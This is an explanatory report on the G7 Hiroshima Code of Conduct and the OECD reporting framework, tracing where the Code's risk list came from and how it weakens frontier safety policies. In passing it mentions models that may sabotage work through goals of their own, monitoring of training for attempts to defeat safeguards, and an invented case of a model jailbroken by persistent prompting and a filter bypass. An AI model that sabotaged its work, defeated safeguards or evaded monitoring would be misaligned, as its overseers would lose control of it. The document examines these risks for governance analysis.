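# The G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct and the OECD reporting framework: what became of developers' risk-management practice

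## What are the Hiroshima Code and the OECD reporting framework?

The Hiroshima Code is a list of eleven actions for organisations that build the most capable AI systems. The Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large industrialised democracies, issued it on 30 October 2023, and it is voluntary. The reporting framework is a public questionnaire on how organisations apply the Code. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, opened it in February 2025 and replaced it with version 2.0 in May 2026. An organisation's published answers are called a HAIP report, after the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 talks that produced the Code.

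Two practices that some AI developers had begun on their own appear throughout both texts: looking for risks across a system's lifecycle, from design through development and deployment to use, and publishing a policy on how the company will manage those risks. Companies wrote the early policies for themselves, about a few extreme dangers. Governments then wrote for a much wider audience, and it is unclear how much of the discipline in the original policies was kept.

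### Why neither text is law

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. It has no legal existence and no permanent secretariat, as the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2026) explains. The presidency rotates each year, and the country that holds it hosts the meetings and supplies the staff. Japan held it in 2023, Italy in 2024, Canada in 2025 and France in 2026. The G7 can issue statements but cannot legislate, so each government decides what to do at home.

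The OECD is a more formal body that can make binding rules, and its *Members and partners* page lists 38 member countries. According to the OECD's guide to its legal instruments, its Council, where the members sit, adopts Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain, and Recommendations, which carry political weight but no legal force. Even Decisions do not bind companies. The OECD's 2019 Recommendation on AI, the first intergovernmental standard on the subject, is not binding. The reporting framework has even less formal standing, as it is a questionnaire that the OECD built at the G7's request.

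The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* offers "voluntary guidance". It is meant for use while the G7 governments work on "more enduring and/or detailed" rules, and each jurisdiction is free to implement it in its own way. Its typical verbs are "should" and "are encouraged to". Even the passage closest to a ban says that organisations "should not" develop or deploy systems that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety.

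Reporting is voluntary too. Under the terms in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an organisation that chooses to report must answer every question, attest that the answers are true to the best of its knowledge, and report again at least every twelve months. OECD staff check that the organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, that no answer is missing and that the links work, but they do not assess the substance of the answers. An organisation that commits to the Code and reports gets its name and logo on an OECD web page. If it acts inconsistently with its own report, the penalty is that the OECD may remove them.

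The OECD says that a listing is neither a certification nor an endorsement, but governments have sometimes described the framework in stronger terms. The French Foreign Ministry, for example, lists among the results of the 2024 G7 summit a mechanism to "certify" organisations that successfully apply the Code.

### Timeline

- **May 2023.** G7 leaders met in Hiroshima and agreed to set up a working group on generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT. The Japan Times (2023) gave lost jobs and fake news as examples of the risks. The leaders' communiqué, in which the G7 gave ministers until the end of the year for these discussions, suggested governance, copyright and transparency as topics.
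- **30 October 2023.** The leaders welcomed the Code and its companion, the Guiding Principles, which has the same eleven headings. In the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023) they called on developers to commit to the Code. Britain's AI Safety Summit opened two days later.
- **1 December 2023.** Digital ministers endorsed the Comprehensive Policy Framework, a package of four elements: an OECD report on generative AI, the Guiding Principles, the Code and a set of joint projects. In the same statement the G7 (2023) extended the Guiding Principles to "all AI actors" and added a twelfth principle, on digital literacy and responsible use.
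- **15 March 2024.** In the Trento Declaration, ministers promised tools to monitor how organisations apply the Code if they commit to it "on a voluntary basis". The wording comes from an annex, the G7's *Advancing the Outcomes of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process (HAIP)*.
- **July to September 2024.** The OECD tried out a draft questionnaire, which the OECD (2024) had designed with input from leading AI developers. Twenty organisations from ten countries took part, among them start-ups, universities and auditing firms, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024).
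- **7 February 2025.** Version 1 opened. The OECD (2025) named thirteen companies that had pledged to complete it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and asked for the first reports by 15 April.
- **April 2025.** The first reports appeared, from 19 organisations. The list in the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* (2025) runs from Google and OpenAI to Fayston Preparatory School. The first round eventually brought in 25 reports, by the count in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.
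- **28 May 2026.** The OECD launched version 2.0, with smaller firms and deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use, whether or not they built the model) more firmly in view. More than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it, the OECD (2026) announced. Between June and September, 31 reports came in, and those that arrive by 15 January 2027 will feed the next analysis, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*.

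The intended audience widened early. The code addressed developers of the most advanced AI systems, and principles for everyone who handles those systems followed only a month later, although the ministers acknowledged in December 2023 that some elements could apply only to developers.

### The eleven actions

The Code covers "advanced AI systems", by which the G7 means the most advanced ones, including foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt) and generative AI systems. Shortened to a line each, the actions are:

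1. Identify, evaluate and mitigate risks across the AI lifecycle, including before deployment.
2. Find and mitigate vulnerabilities after deployment and, where appropriate, incidents and patterns of misuse.
3. Report publicly on what systems can do, where they fall short, and which uses are appropriate or inappropriate.
4. Share information and report incidents across industry, government, civil society and academia.
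5. Develop, implement and disclose policies for AI governance and risk management.
6. Invest in security, covering buildings, computer networks and threats from insiders.
7. Where technically feasible, help users to recognise AI-generated content, for instance through watermarks.
8. Give priority to research that reduces societal, safety and security risks, and to investment in mitigation.
9. Give priority to systems that address the world's greatest challenges, such as climate, health and education.
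10. Help to develop international technical standards and, where appropriate, adopt them.
11. Manage the data that goes into systems, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

Action 1 corresponds to the first of the two practices, searching for risks, and Action 5 to the second, publishing a policy. The G7 gave all eleven actions the same standing, so safeguards against catastrophe appear alongside digital education and work on standards. The text under Action 1 lists the specific dangers, which trace back to earlier commitments by companies.

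### What a frontier safety framework contains

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a research organisation that tests such models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September, a month before the Code. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the policies part by part.

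A policy of this kind starts by naming severe risks, most commonly help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. For each risk, the developer sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it promises to act. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did.

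Evaluations show whether a model has reached the threshold. They have to draw out everything the model can do, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. They also have to happen at set times, typically during training, before release and afterwards. Safeguards are designed to take effect when a model reaches the threshold. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, against theft, while others restrict what users can get the released model to do.

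Another element is the stopping rule, a commitment not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the developer cannot keep below a stated level. Meta's policy, for instance, is to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk. The last elements are governance and publication. Someone has to be responsible for the decision, someone else has to oversee it, and outsiders need the text to hold the company to it.

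To combine these parts in an invented example, suppose a company called Larkspur trains large models and names one severe risk, that a model might help an amateur shut down a town's water supply. Before every release, it asks twenty untrained volunteers, each using the model, to attack a replica control system. If at least two succeed, Larkspur tightens security around the weights, blocks such requests and repeats the test. If at least two still succeed, it does not release the model. A safety officer who does not report to the head of sales signs off on the result, and the company publishes the whole policy on its website.

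Suppose Larkspur rewrites the policy as "we test our models for cyber risks and apply appropriate mitigations". That statement could be entirely true, and the company could still release the same model after the same failed test without breaking its promise.

Not all published policies contain the full set of parts. All twelve policies in METR's comparison include safeguards on deployment and some form of accountability, but only nine include capability thresholds. Nine have conditions for halting deployment, eight have conditions for halting development, and seven include a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities in testing. The nine policies with thresholds all have a condition for halting deployment, development or both. Naver and NVIDIA have a halting condition without a threshold, and Cohere has neither. The practice that governments drew on was therefore uneven, and it would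 be unfair to measure the Hiroshima texts against an ideal that a quarter of the published policies did not meet.

### Dilution and generalisation

When a concept moves from one text to another, two quite different things can happen to it.

Dilution means that the new text adopts the concept but drops the part that binds conduct, such as the trigger, the measure or the required response. For example, a restaurant may require its cooks to throw away cooked rice after two hours at room temperature. If a new manager replaces that rule with "handle leftovers responsibly", the new rule covers the same subject and may even sound more earnest, but it is too vague for anyone to show that a cook has broken it.

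Generalisation means applying the concept to more organisations or more kinds of risk while keeping the part that is binding. For example, a country generalises its seat belt law when it extends the requirement from the front seats of a car to the back seats and keeps the same fine. The law then covers more people, and an officer at the roadside can still tell who is complying.

Here, a text "binds" an organisation if it commits the organisation to something definite enough for an outsider to recognise a breach. The word cannot refer to legal force, since the companies' own frameworks were also mostly voluntary. Both voluntary codes and statutes can pass or fail this test. A text can also be diluted even as its reach widens. If the country had extended its seat-belt law to the back seats only as advice, the law would have covered more passengers but still been diluted.

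## Where did the Code's list of risks come from?

Most of the Code's list of risks came from a list that seven American AI companies had accepted at the White House three months earlier. Action 1 of the Code names seven kinds of risk. Five closely follow the five on the White House list, in the same order and often in the same words. The G7 widened most of these and added the other two. It is harder to establish who did the drafting, because the United States had also consulted the other G7 countries about the White House text.

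### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In the first, the companies agree to red-team their models (have people deliberately attack or misuse them to find weaknesses) and to give "significant attention" to five subjects. In September eight more companies, including Cohere, IBM and Nvidia, signed a second version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which has the same five subjects.

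All eight promises have a counterpart in the Code. Red-teaming is part of Action 1, and rewards for outsiders who report flaws are part of Action 2. Public reporting became Action 3, information sharing Action 4, security Action 6, the marking of AI-generated content Action 7, research on societal risks Action 8, and the use of AI to address major global problems Action 9. Actions 5 (risk-management policies), 10 (technical standards) and 11 (data) have no matching promise, although the companies mentioned shared standards under other headings.

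The Code's list of risks has a clear precedent in the July White House commitments, but Action 5, which calls for a published risk policy, is an important addition. The companies had promised to disclose their "red-teaming and safety procedures" in the reports that accompany new models, but not to publish a standing policy on risk.

### The two lists side by side

| Risk | White House, July 2023 | The Code, October 2023 | What the G7 did |
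|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "Bio, chemical, and radiological risks"; systems may "lower barriers to entry" | "Chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear risks"; systems may "lower barriers to entry, including for non-state actors" | Kept the wording; added nuclear weapons and non-state actors |
| Cyberattacks | "Cyber capabilities" that "aid vulnerability discovery" | "Offensive cyber capabilities" that "enable vulnerability discovery" | Kept almost every word |
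| Health and safety | "system interaction and tool use"; "the capacity to control physical systems" | The same two phrases, under "Risks to health and/or Safety" | Kept the wording; added a heading and interference with critical infrastructure |
| Self-replication | "make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'" | "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models" | Kept the wording; added the training of other models |
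| Bias and legal violations | "Societal risks, such as bias and discrimination" | "harmful bias and discrimination" or "violation of applicable legal frameworks" | Reworded; added breaches of law, including privacy law |
| Democracy and human rights | No entry | "Threats to democratic values and human rights", including disinformation | Added |
| Chain reactions | No entry | "a chain reaction with considerable negative effects" on a city, a field of activity or a community | Added |

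The entry on cyberattacks is the best evidence of copying. The G7 put "offensive" at the front, changed "aid" to "enable", and otherwise kept a passage of nearly forty words unchanged. The passage includes a reservation that such abilities "could also have useful defensive applications" and might belong in a system. Two groups writing separately might both list cyberattacks as a risk, but they are unlikely to add the same reservation in the same words.

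Another trace of the White House text appears just below the list, in a sentence under Action 1 stating that "Organizations making these commitments" should support research on making systems robust against misuse. In the White House text, "Companies making this commitment" promise research on the same subject. The phrase fits a document with signatories better than it fits the Code, which is only guidance.

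The companies' commitment to "significant attention" became weaker in the Code, under which organisations "devote attention to the following risks as appropriate". The September version of the American commitments, which came before the Code, had already limited the duty to subjects relevant to a model's capabilities and use.

Of the two new entries, the one on democracy seems to draw on earlier G7 work. In July and August 2023 the OECD compiled a report on G7 members' concerns about generative AI. The summary of it in the G7 ministers' statement of 7 September includes disinformation, privacy and fairness, but not biological weapons or self-replication. The other new entry, on chain reactions, has no counterpart in either the White House text or the ministers' statement. It also differs from the entries on weapons and self-replication, which concern what a model can do, because it describes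 a scale of damage that could follow from almost any failure. A faulty software update that shut down a city's hospitals would qualify, and so would a model-assisted attack on its power supply.

### Weights, provenance and public reporting

Elsewhere, too, the G7 copied phrases while broadening what they covered and relaxing some of the requirements.

Both texts call for a "robust insider threat detection program" for model weights, matching the protection of a company's most valuable trade secrets. The G7 also covered servers and datasets and added regular security reviews. But the White House text limits access to the weights to "those whose job function requires it", while the Code calls only for "limited access". Almost any restriction would satisfy the Code's wording, whereas an auditor could check compliance with the White House rule against a staff list.

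Provenance means information about where a piece of content came from. In both documents, it should show which model or service produced the content, but it does not have to identify the user. The companies had promised provenance information only for sound and images. The G7 dropped that restriction, so the Code can also cover text, but it added the condition "where appropriate and technically feasible".

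Both texts provide for a public report on every significant new release, covering evaluations, the results of red-teaming and the "significant limitations in performance" that affect how people should use the system. The G7 added risks to human rights to what the reports should cover and asked organisations to keep them up to date. It dropped the White House text's specific inclusion of dangerous-capability evaluations among the results to publish, as far as publication is responsible. The Code mentions dangerous capabilities only under Action 4, as information to share responsibly "as appropriate".

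### Which systems each text covers

The July commitments about particular models cover only generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text names models that define this frontier, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2, so on the day of the announcement these commitments applied to no released model. Ee and O'Brien (2023), in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, considered this explicit focus on frontier models one of the notable things about the announcement. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that it excluded systems no more capable than GPT-4 and seemed to exclude narrower systems as well.

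In September the White House changed the threshold for the second group of companies, so that the commitments cover models more powerful than the signing company's own most advanced one. This was sensible, because a firm such as Adobe or Salesforce might never build a model beyond the industry's frontier, and under the July wording it could have signed without ever having to act on those points.

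The Code covers "the most advanced AI systems" but contains no reference model and no test for what counts as most advanced. A model finished in late 2023 that was exactly as good as GPT-4 would plainly have been out of scope under the July wording. Under the Code, both the company that made it and the company's critics could have argued that it was in or out of scope.

In other respects the Code is broader than the White House text. It can cover systems already on the market and advanced systems that are not generative. Universities, charities and public bodies can endorse it, as well as companies. The White House text had named signatories, each of which made the promises itself, whereas the G7 issued the Code as a general call. An organisation therefore has to volunteer before anyone can hold it to the Code.

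### How the G7 arrived at the Code

The G7 presents the Code as building on the OECD AI Principles of 2019, which fairly describes the Code's values but not its list of risks. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) places the OECD text among documents from the late 2010s and early 2020s that emphasised human rights, democracy, fairness, privacy, safety and accountability. The list's entry on democratic values belongs to that tradition, but the entries on weapons and self-copying models reflect newer worries that grew with the large general-purpose models.

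Officials were discussing a voluntary international code before the White House commitments existed. On 31 May 2023 Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's digital policy chief, announced that the EU and the United States were writing one together. According to Inside Privacy's *EU and US Lawmakers Agree to Draft AI Code of Conduct* (2023), the code would cover risk audits and transparency, among other things, and the two would present it to G7 leaders as a joint proposal. Newsday's *US, Europe working on voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023) reported that Vestager expected a draft within weeks.

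Seven weeks later the White House published the AI companies' promises and, in the same document, pledged to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". The following week the American secretaries of state and commerce, Antony Blinken and Gina Raimondo, wrote in *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly* that they planned to use the Hiroshima process to "expand and internationalise these commitments" over the coming weeks.

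The result was visible by 7 September, when G7 digital ministers published ten possible principles for developers. Several have almost the same headings as the American promises. The third, for example, is to report publicly on models' "capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The fifth, to "develop and disclose risk management plans", is an early version of Action 5. The statement does not list specific dangers to test for.

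Anthropic's published Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework from a company, cannot be the source of the idea of disclosing risk-management plans. The policy came out on 19 September, twelve days after the ministers had written that idea down, although officials may have known of the company's thinking earlier. The policy is also an unlikely source for the list of dangers. *Responsible Scaling*, a review by the think tank IAPS, recommended that Anthropic set separate thresholds for biological and cyber misuse instead of treating misuse as one category. The July list, which Anthropic had signed, already separated the two.

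IAPS compared Anthropic's policy with British government guidance on "responsible capability scaling", an approach in which a developer defines rising levels of risk and applies stricter measures at each. The British government's paper *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* came out in October 2023, too late to have shaped the September principles. Britain took part in the G7 talks, so either project could have influenced the other, but the Code's list of risks includes no such risk levels.

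Public consultation was late and short. G7 ministers agreed on a draft of eleven principles, and on 13 October the European Commission opened a survey on it (European Commission, *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*, 2023). Responses were due by 20 October, according to the law firm Covington (2023). Davies notes in *Response to EC Consultation on Draft G7 Guiding Principles* that the Commission asked whether the principles should apply to organisations developing, deploying or distributing advanced systems. In the United States, the trade association SIIA (2023) sent its comments to the Departments of State and Commerce on 24 October, six days before the Code appeared.

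But people were commenting on the principles, not the Code. SIIA still called the code of conduct "forthcoming", and Covington reported that the G7 would compile it after the survey closed. Covington's summary of the draft principles mentions testing for risks but no list of them. So it is quite possible that nobody outside government had a chance to comment on the seven risks before the leaders welcomed them.

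Two changes between the draft and the final texts weakened the wording. Under the G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* (2023), organisations should have processes to evaluate and mitigate risks "throughout the AI lifecycle". The final principles and the Code both have "where feasible throughout the AI lifecycle" instead.

The other change concerns training data. By Covington's account, the draft called for safeguards on personal data, data protected by intellectual property and data that could give a model harmful capabilities. Action 11 of the final Code omits the third category, the one closest to the concerns of frontier safety, and keeps the other two. An organisation that trains a model on detailed instructions for growing pathogens may still have to deal with the resulting risk under Action 1, but the Code does not call for safeguards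 on the data itself.

The last stage took place between governments. Table.Media's *G7 agree on code of conduct for AI* (2023), citing government sources, reported that the governments reached agreement while Volker Wissing, then Germany's digital minister, was visiting the United States. He wanted to coordinate AI policy with Washington.

### Borrowing or shared drafting?

Several participants traced the Code to the July commitments. Inflection, one of the seven original signatories of those commitments, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the Code "builds on existing commitments, like those made at the White House in July". The US State Department's *US International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* (2024) goes further, stating that the United States "internationalized and expanded on the voluntary commitments" through the G7.

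Neither source is neutral, since Inflection had an interest in presenting its existing promises as the global standard and the State Department was describing an American diplomatic success. The European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) also claims credit for the EU, presenting the principles as the joint work of the EU and the other G7 members. Blinken and Raimondo's statement carries more weight than any of these because they announced the plan in July, before there was a result to take credit for.

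Some evidence supports the rival explanation that the two texts resemble each other because the same governments worked on both. In July the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) listed twenty countries that the administration had already consulted, including all six other G7 countries. The September announcement, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), dates this consultation to the period of "developing these commitments". Some of the wording that looks American may therefore have begun as a suggestion from Japan or the UK. The EU is not on the list, but it had its own joint project with the United States from May.

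Habuka and Socol de la Osa offer some indirect support for a shared origin, in which the G7 wrote down what its members already broadly agreed on. They compared the Code with AI rules and policies across the G7 and found a high degree of interoperability, meaning that they fit together well. The EU's AI Act and the law that Canada had proposed apply across industries, while Japan, Britain and the United States leaned towards rules for particular industries or for powerful foundation models. But all of them concentrate on high-risk uses and share principles such as transparency and the prevention of bias.

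That finding is weaker evidence of the list's origins than it seems, because some of the policies that Habuka and Socol de la Osa discuss in their 2024 paper are newer than the Code. Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, for instance, date from April 2024, so their fit with the Code could mean that Japan followed it. Agreement on principles also cannot explain why the Code and the White House text share an aside about the defensive uses of hacking tools, so whoever drafted that part of the Code must have worked from the White House text.

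The two explanations are compatible. Most likely, the governments drafted the Code together and started from the American text for much of it. Borrowing explains the first five risks, and negotiation among governments with broader concerns better explains the inclusion of democracy, human rights and breaches of law.

It is unclear which government proposed the entry on chain reactions, who inserted "where feasible", why the clause on harmful training data disappeared, or whether public comments changed any of the wording. The leaders' statement of 30 October credits "relevant ministers" with the progress and names no drafter. It is also unclear who wrote the original five risks in July. The White House wrote that it had "secured" the commitments and that the companies had "chosen to undertake" them, so the list may have come from the companies' own safety staff or from officials who asked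 the companies to sign it.

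## How does the Code ask developers to find and test for risks?

Actions 1, 2 and 4 of the Code ask developers to test a system while building it, fix the problems the tests reveal, monitor it after release and share what they learn about dangers. Frontier developers would recognise most of these steps. The G7 let them decide how often to test and what to do about a bad result.

### Testing before release

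Action 1 calls for "diverse internal and independent external testing measures", and the only method it names is red-teaming. Outside testers are useful because a company's own staff have launch dates to meet and may share the same blind spots. But the G7 did not define "independent". A government institute would qualify, and so might a consultancy that the developer chooses and pays. The G7 also gave no guidance on how much access outside testers should get, or for how long.

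The tests should take place in "secure environments". The Code gives no reason, but the aim is probably to stop outsiders from stealing the model or the results, and to stop the model from doing damage during the test. For example, a test of whether a model can break into servers should run on a network that contains no servers in real use.

The Code asks developers to test at "several checkpoints throughout the AI lifecycle", particularly before deployment and before the system goes on the market. It also asks them to use the results in deciding what to do next, and to apply "appropriate mitigation" to the risks they find.

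Action 1 also covers traceability, the ability to follow a system's behaviour back to the data, processes and decisions behind it. If a tester gets a model to explain how to make a poison, records help engineers find the source in the training data and see who approved the use of that data. Developers should document their testing and mitigation and keep technical documentation up to date.

### Monitoring and sharing after release

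Under Action 2, developers should monitor released systems for vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse. The G7 encouraged them to enlist outsiders through bounties, contests or prizes, to keep records of reported incidents, and to work with others on fixes. This makes sense because a popular system's users will try things that no test team thought of. The main sentence of Action 2 also advises using AI systems "as intended", which is odd because that advice suits a customer better than a developer.

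Under Action 4, developers should share information outside the company, including with other developers, governments, civil society, academia and the public. This information covers evaluation reports, safety and security risks, dangerous capabilities (intended or not) and attempts to get around safeguards. Sharing it can prevent harm, because a technique that defeats one company's safeguards may well defeat another's. But the Code doesn't define an incident, set a deadline for reporting or specify where to send reports, and any reporting should protect intellectual property.

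Such sharing can be fast. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, disclosed that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Action 4 covers this kind of information, but a developer following only the Code could have shared the same finding months later, with a few chosen partners, and called that appropriate.

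### Where the lifecycle idea comes from

The idea of managing risk at every stage of a system's life is older than the frontier safety frameworks. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) divides the lifecycle into four phases: design, data and models; verification and validation; deployment; and operation and monitoring. The Recommendation applies to all kinds of AI, from credit-scoring software to chatbots.

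Parts of Action 1 closely follow the OECD Recommendation, which says that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk" and that organisations should trace "datasets, processes and decisions". Both phrases appear almost unchanged in the Code. But the OECD wrote that organisations "should ensure traceability", while the G7 wrote that developers "should seek to enable" it. The OECD also called for systematic risk management in each phase of the AI lifecycle "on a continuous basis", whereas the Code's passage on testing refers to "several checkpoints".

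The OECD drew in turn on general methods of risk management. The OECD's *Advancing accountability in AI*, a report of February 2023, combines the AI lifecycle with sources such as ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk in any organisation, and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST. The report sets out four steps to repeat at each phase:

1. Define the scope, the context and the criteria.
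2. Assess the risks, including how likely and how harmful they are.
3. Treat them, by ceasing, preventing or mitigating the harm.
4. Govern the whole process through monitoring, documentation and consultation.

The OECD's *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management* (2023) compared several AI risk-management frameworks and found that they all followed a similar process. That probably made the lifecycle attractive to the G7, whose members could adopt it without choosing one country's system over another's.

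Measured against the four steps, Actions 1 and 2 are strong on assessing and treating risks but contain almost nothing on defining criteria. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of risk management across industries in which the first step, planning, includes setting criteria for how much risk is acceptable. American aviation rules, for instance, allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, so an engineer can tell whether a test result is good enough.

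### Testing by phase and testing by capability

A lifecycle approach ties testing to the stages of a project, but frontier developers mostly tie it to what the model can do. They do this because a model may gain a dangerous ability during training, or after release when someone connects it to better tools.

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, Google carries out a full assessment of dangerous capabilities before it first releases a new frontier model to outsiders, although it may skip this for low-risk releases, such as one to a few trusted testers. For later versions, it first checks whether the model has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance". If so, and if the change could undermine the case for regarding the risk as acceptable, Google repeats the full assessment. The updated model may still be in the operation phase of its lifecycle. The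 Code calls for risk management throughout deployment, but it does not specifically name a jump in capability as a reason to test again.

Campos and colleagues recommend that developers test a model whenever the computing power used to train it has grown by a set proportion. They also recommend testing at fixed intervals, because new tools and better prompting can make a finished model more capable without further training.

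Fixed testing deadlines make lapses easy to identify, but they can also lead developers to rush. The version history of Anthropic's policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 admission that the company had finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month interval ended. The Code asks for testing at "several checkpoints", which sets no deadline for identifying such a lapse. Anthropic responded by lengthening the interval to six months, on the grounds that rushing made the tests worse.

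Companies have also begun to assess the risks of models used internally. Early concern centred on public release, but a capable model can do damage while only staff are using it, or even during training. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those already analysed. The requirement covers two kinds of risk, sabotage by a model with goals of its own and the automation of research.

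OpenAI has changed how it trains models more than any other developer has. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a "Critical" level of capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. According to the review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company had not yet specified those safeguards. What they should be became an urgent question with Astra. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring.

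The new monitoring covers all such training, and all evaluations, in which models at or above a certain capability level use tools. Automated systems check for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. When they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

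In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run of this type. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company was organising its safeguards around three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. Frontier practice has therefore returned to a lifecycle approach, with an internal deployment stage that the Code lacks.

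The Code gives developers no instructions on internal use, but it would be harsh to blame the G7 for failing to foresee all this in 2023. The wording of Action 1 is broad enough to include risks during development, and the G7 called the Code a "living document" that it would update as necessary.

### A dangerous biology model, step by step

Suppose a company called Marram follows the Code and has no other safety policy. It is building a large general-purpose model. Nobody knows it yet, but the model will be able to help a biology student get past the laboratory mistakes that usually stop amateurs from growing a dangerous virus.

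Marram should keep a record of its datasets and the decisions behind them, including whether to leave the riskiest virology papers out of the training data. The Code offers no advice on that choice because the final text omits the draft principles' clause on harmful data. Marram keeps the papers in and records its decision.

Marram tests the model halfway through training and again at the end. The testers know to look for biological weapons risks because these are on the G7's list. At the halfway point, the model diagnoses failed experiments about as well as a second-year student, and by the end it outperforms most of Marram's own biologists. The Code contains no standard for judging whether that result is a danger or a selling point for drug companies.

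Anthropic's policy at least describes the kind of model testers should look for, one that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. Someone still has to decide what "significantly" means, but a tester can work out from this description which people to recruit for an experiment and what to compare.

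**Internal use.** Before the launch, Marram gives the model to 400 employees. It still has a duty to identify and mitigate risks, since Action 1 covers development as well as deployment, but it is unclear whether internal use counts as deployment and so calls for another round of tests. The company frameworks have gaps here too. Google requires its safeguards against misuse only for external deployment, although it also expects the model's weights to be secure. Anthropic's 30-day rule does not cover biology.

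**Release.** Marram hires a biosecurity firm to attack the model for ten days. The firm finds that the model refuses direct requests but complies after an hour of persistent prompting, so Marram adds a filter that blocks the prompts the firm used. The company has now done internal testing, external testing, red-teaming and mitigation. The Code does not specify whether ten days was long enough, whether the firm should also attack the filter, or whose view prevails if the firm thinks the filter is too weak. The preamble's warning against "substantial risks" to safety does not answer these questions, because Marram decides which risks are substantial.

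**After release.** Three weeks later, a user claims a bounty for a prompt that gets past the filter. The Code is more useful here. Marram should record the report, fix the weakness and share what it has learned with other developers, whose filters may have the same weakness. But the Code sets no deadline for these steps and includes no instruction to take the model offline in the meantime. When the OECD revised its Recommendation in May 2024, six months after the Code, it added that mechanisms should exist, as appropriate, to override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk causing undue harm. The Code has no such passage, although "appropriate action" under Action 2 could include withdrawing the model.

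Marram could complete every stage in good faith and still release the model with its dangerous ability easy to access. A more careful company following the same text might have delayed the release for months.

### "As appropriate" and other qualifiers

The word "appropriate" occurs thirteen times in Actions 1, 2 and 4, and every use except one, in an aside on defensive hacking, limits something the developer should do. Some of these limits are harmless, but others determine whether the developer has a duty at all. For example, organisations "commit" to pay attention to seven listed risks, and "commit" is among the strongest verbs in the Code, but "as appropriate" lets each organisation decide which of those risks deserve attention.

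"Commensurate to the risks" comes from the sentence that introduces all eleven actions. The principle is good, since a model that restores old photographs needs less scrutiny than one that designs proteins. In the OECD's 2023 report, which has similar wording, organisations treat risks in a way commensurate with their likelihood and scope, but only after assessing both. The Code applies the phrase to testing too, which is circular, because a developer needs to know how dangerous a model is to decide how hard to test it, and needs to test it to find out how dangerous it is. A company that expects little danger can therefore justify light testing, which is likely to confirm its expectation.

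The phrase "unreasonable risks", like the passage on traceability, comes from the OECD. In the OECD's version, a system should pose no unreasonable safety risk under "normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions". The G7 left out these conditions, and with them the useful point that a developer should be responsible for misuse it could have foreseen. Courts give words like "unreasonable" meaning case by case, but no court or regulator decides cases under the Code.

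"Systemic risks" is the hardest of these phrases to apply. Organisations should work with others to address the listed risks, "in particular systemic risks", but the Code does not define the term or specify which listed risks it covers. The entry on chain reactions is an obvious candidate, but it is unclear whether a single attack with a home-grown virus would count.

### Are the duties empty?

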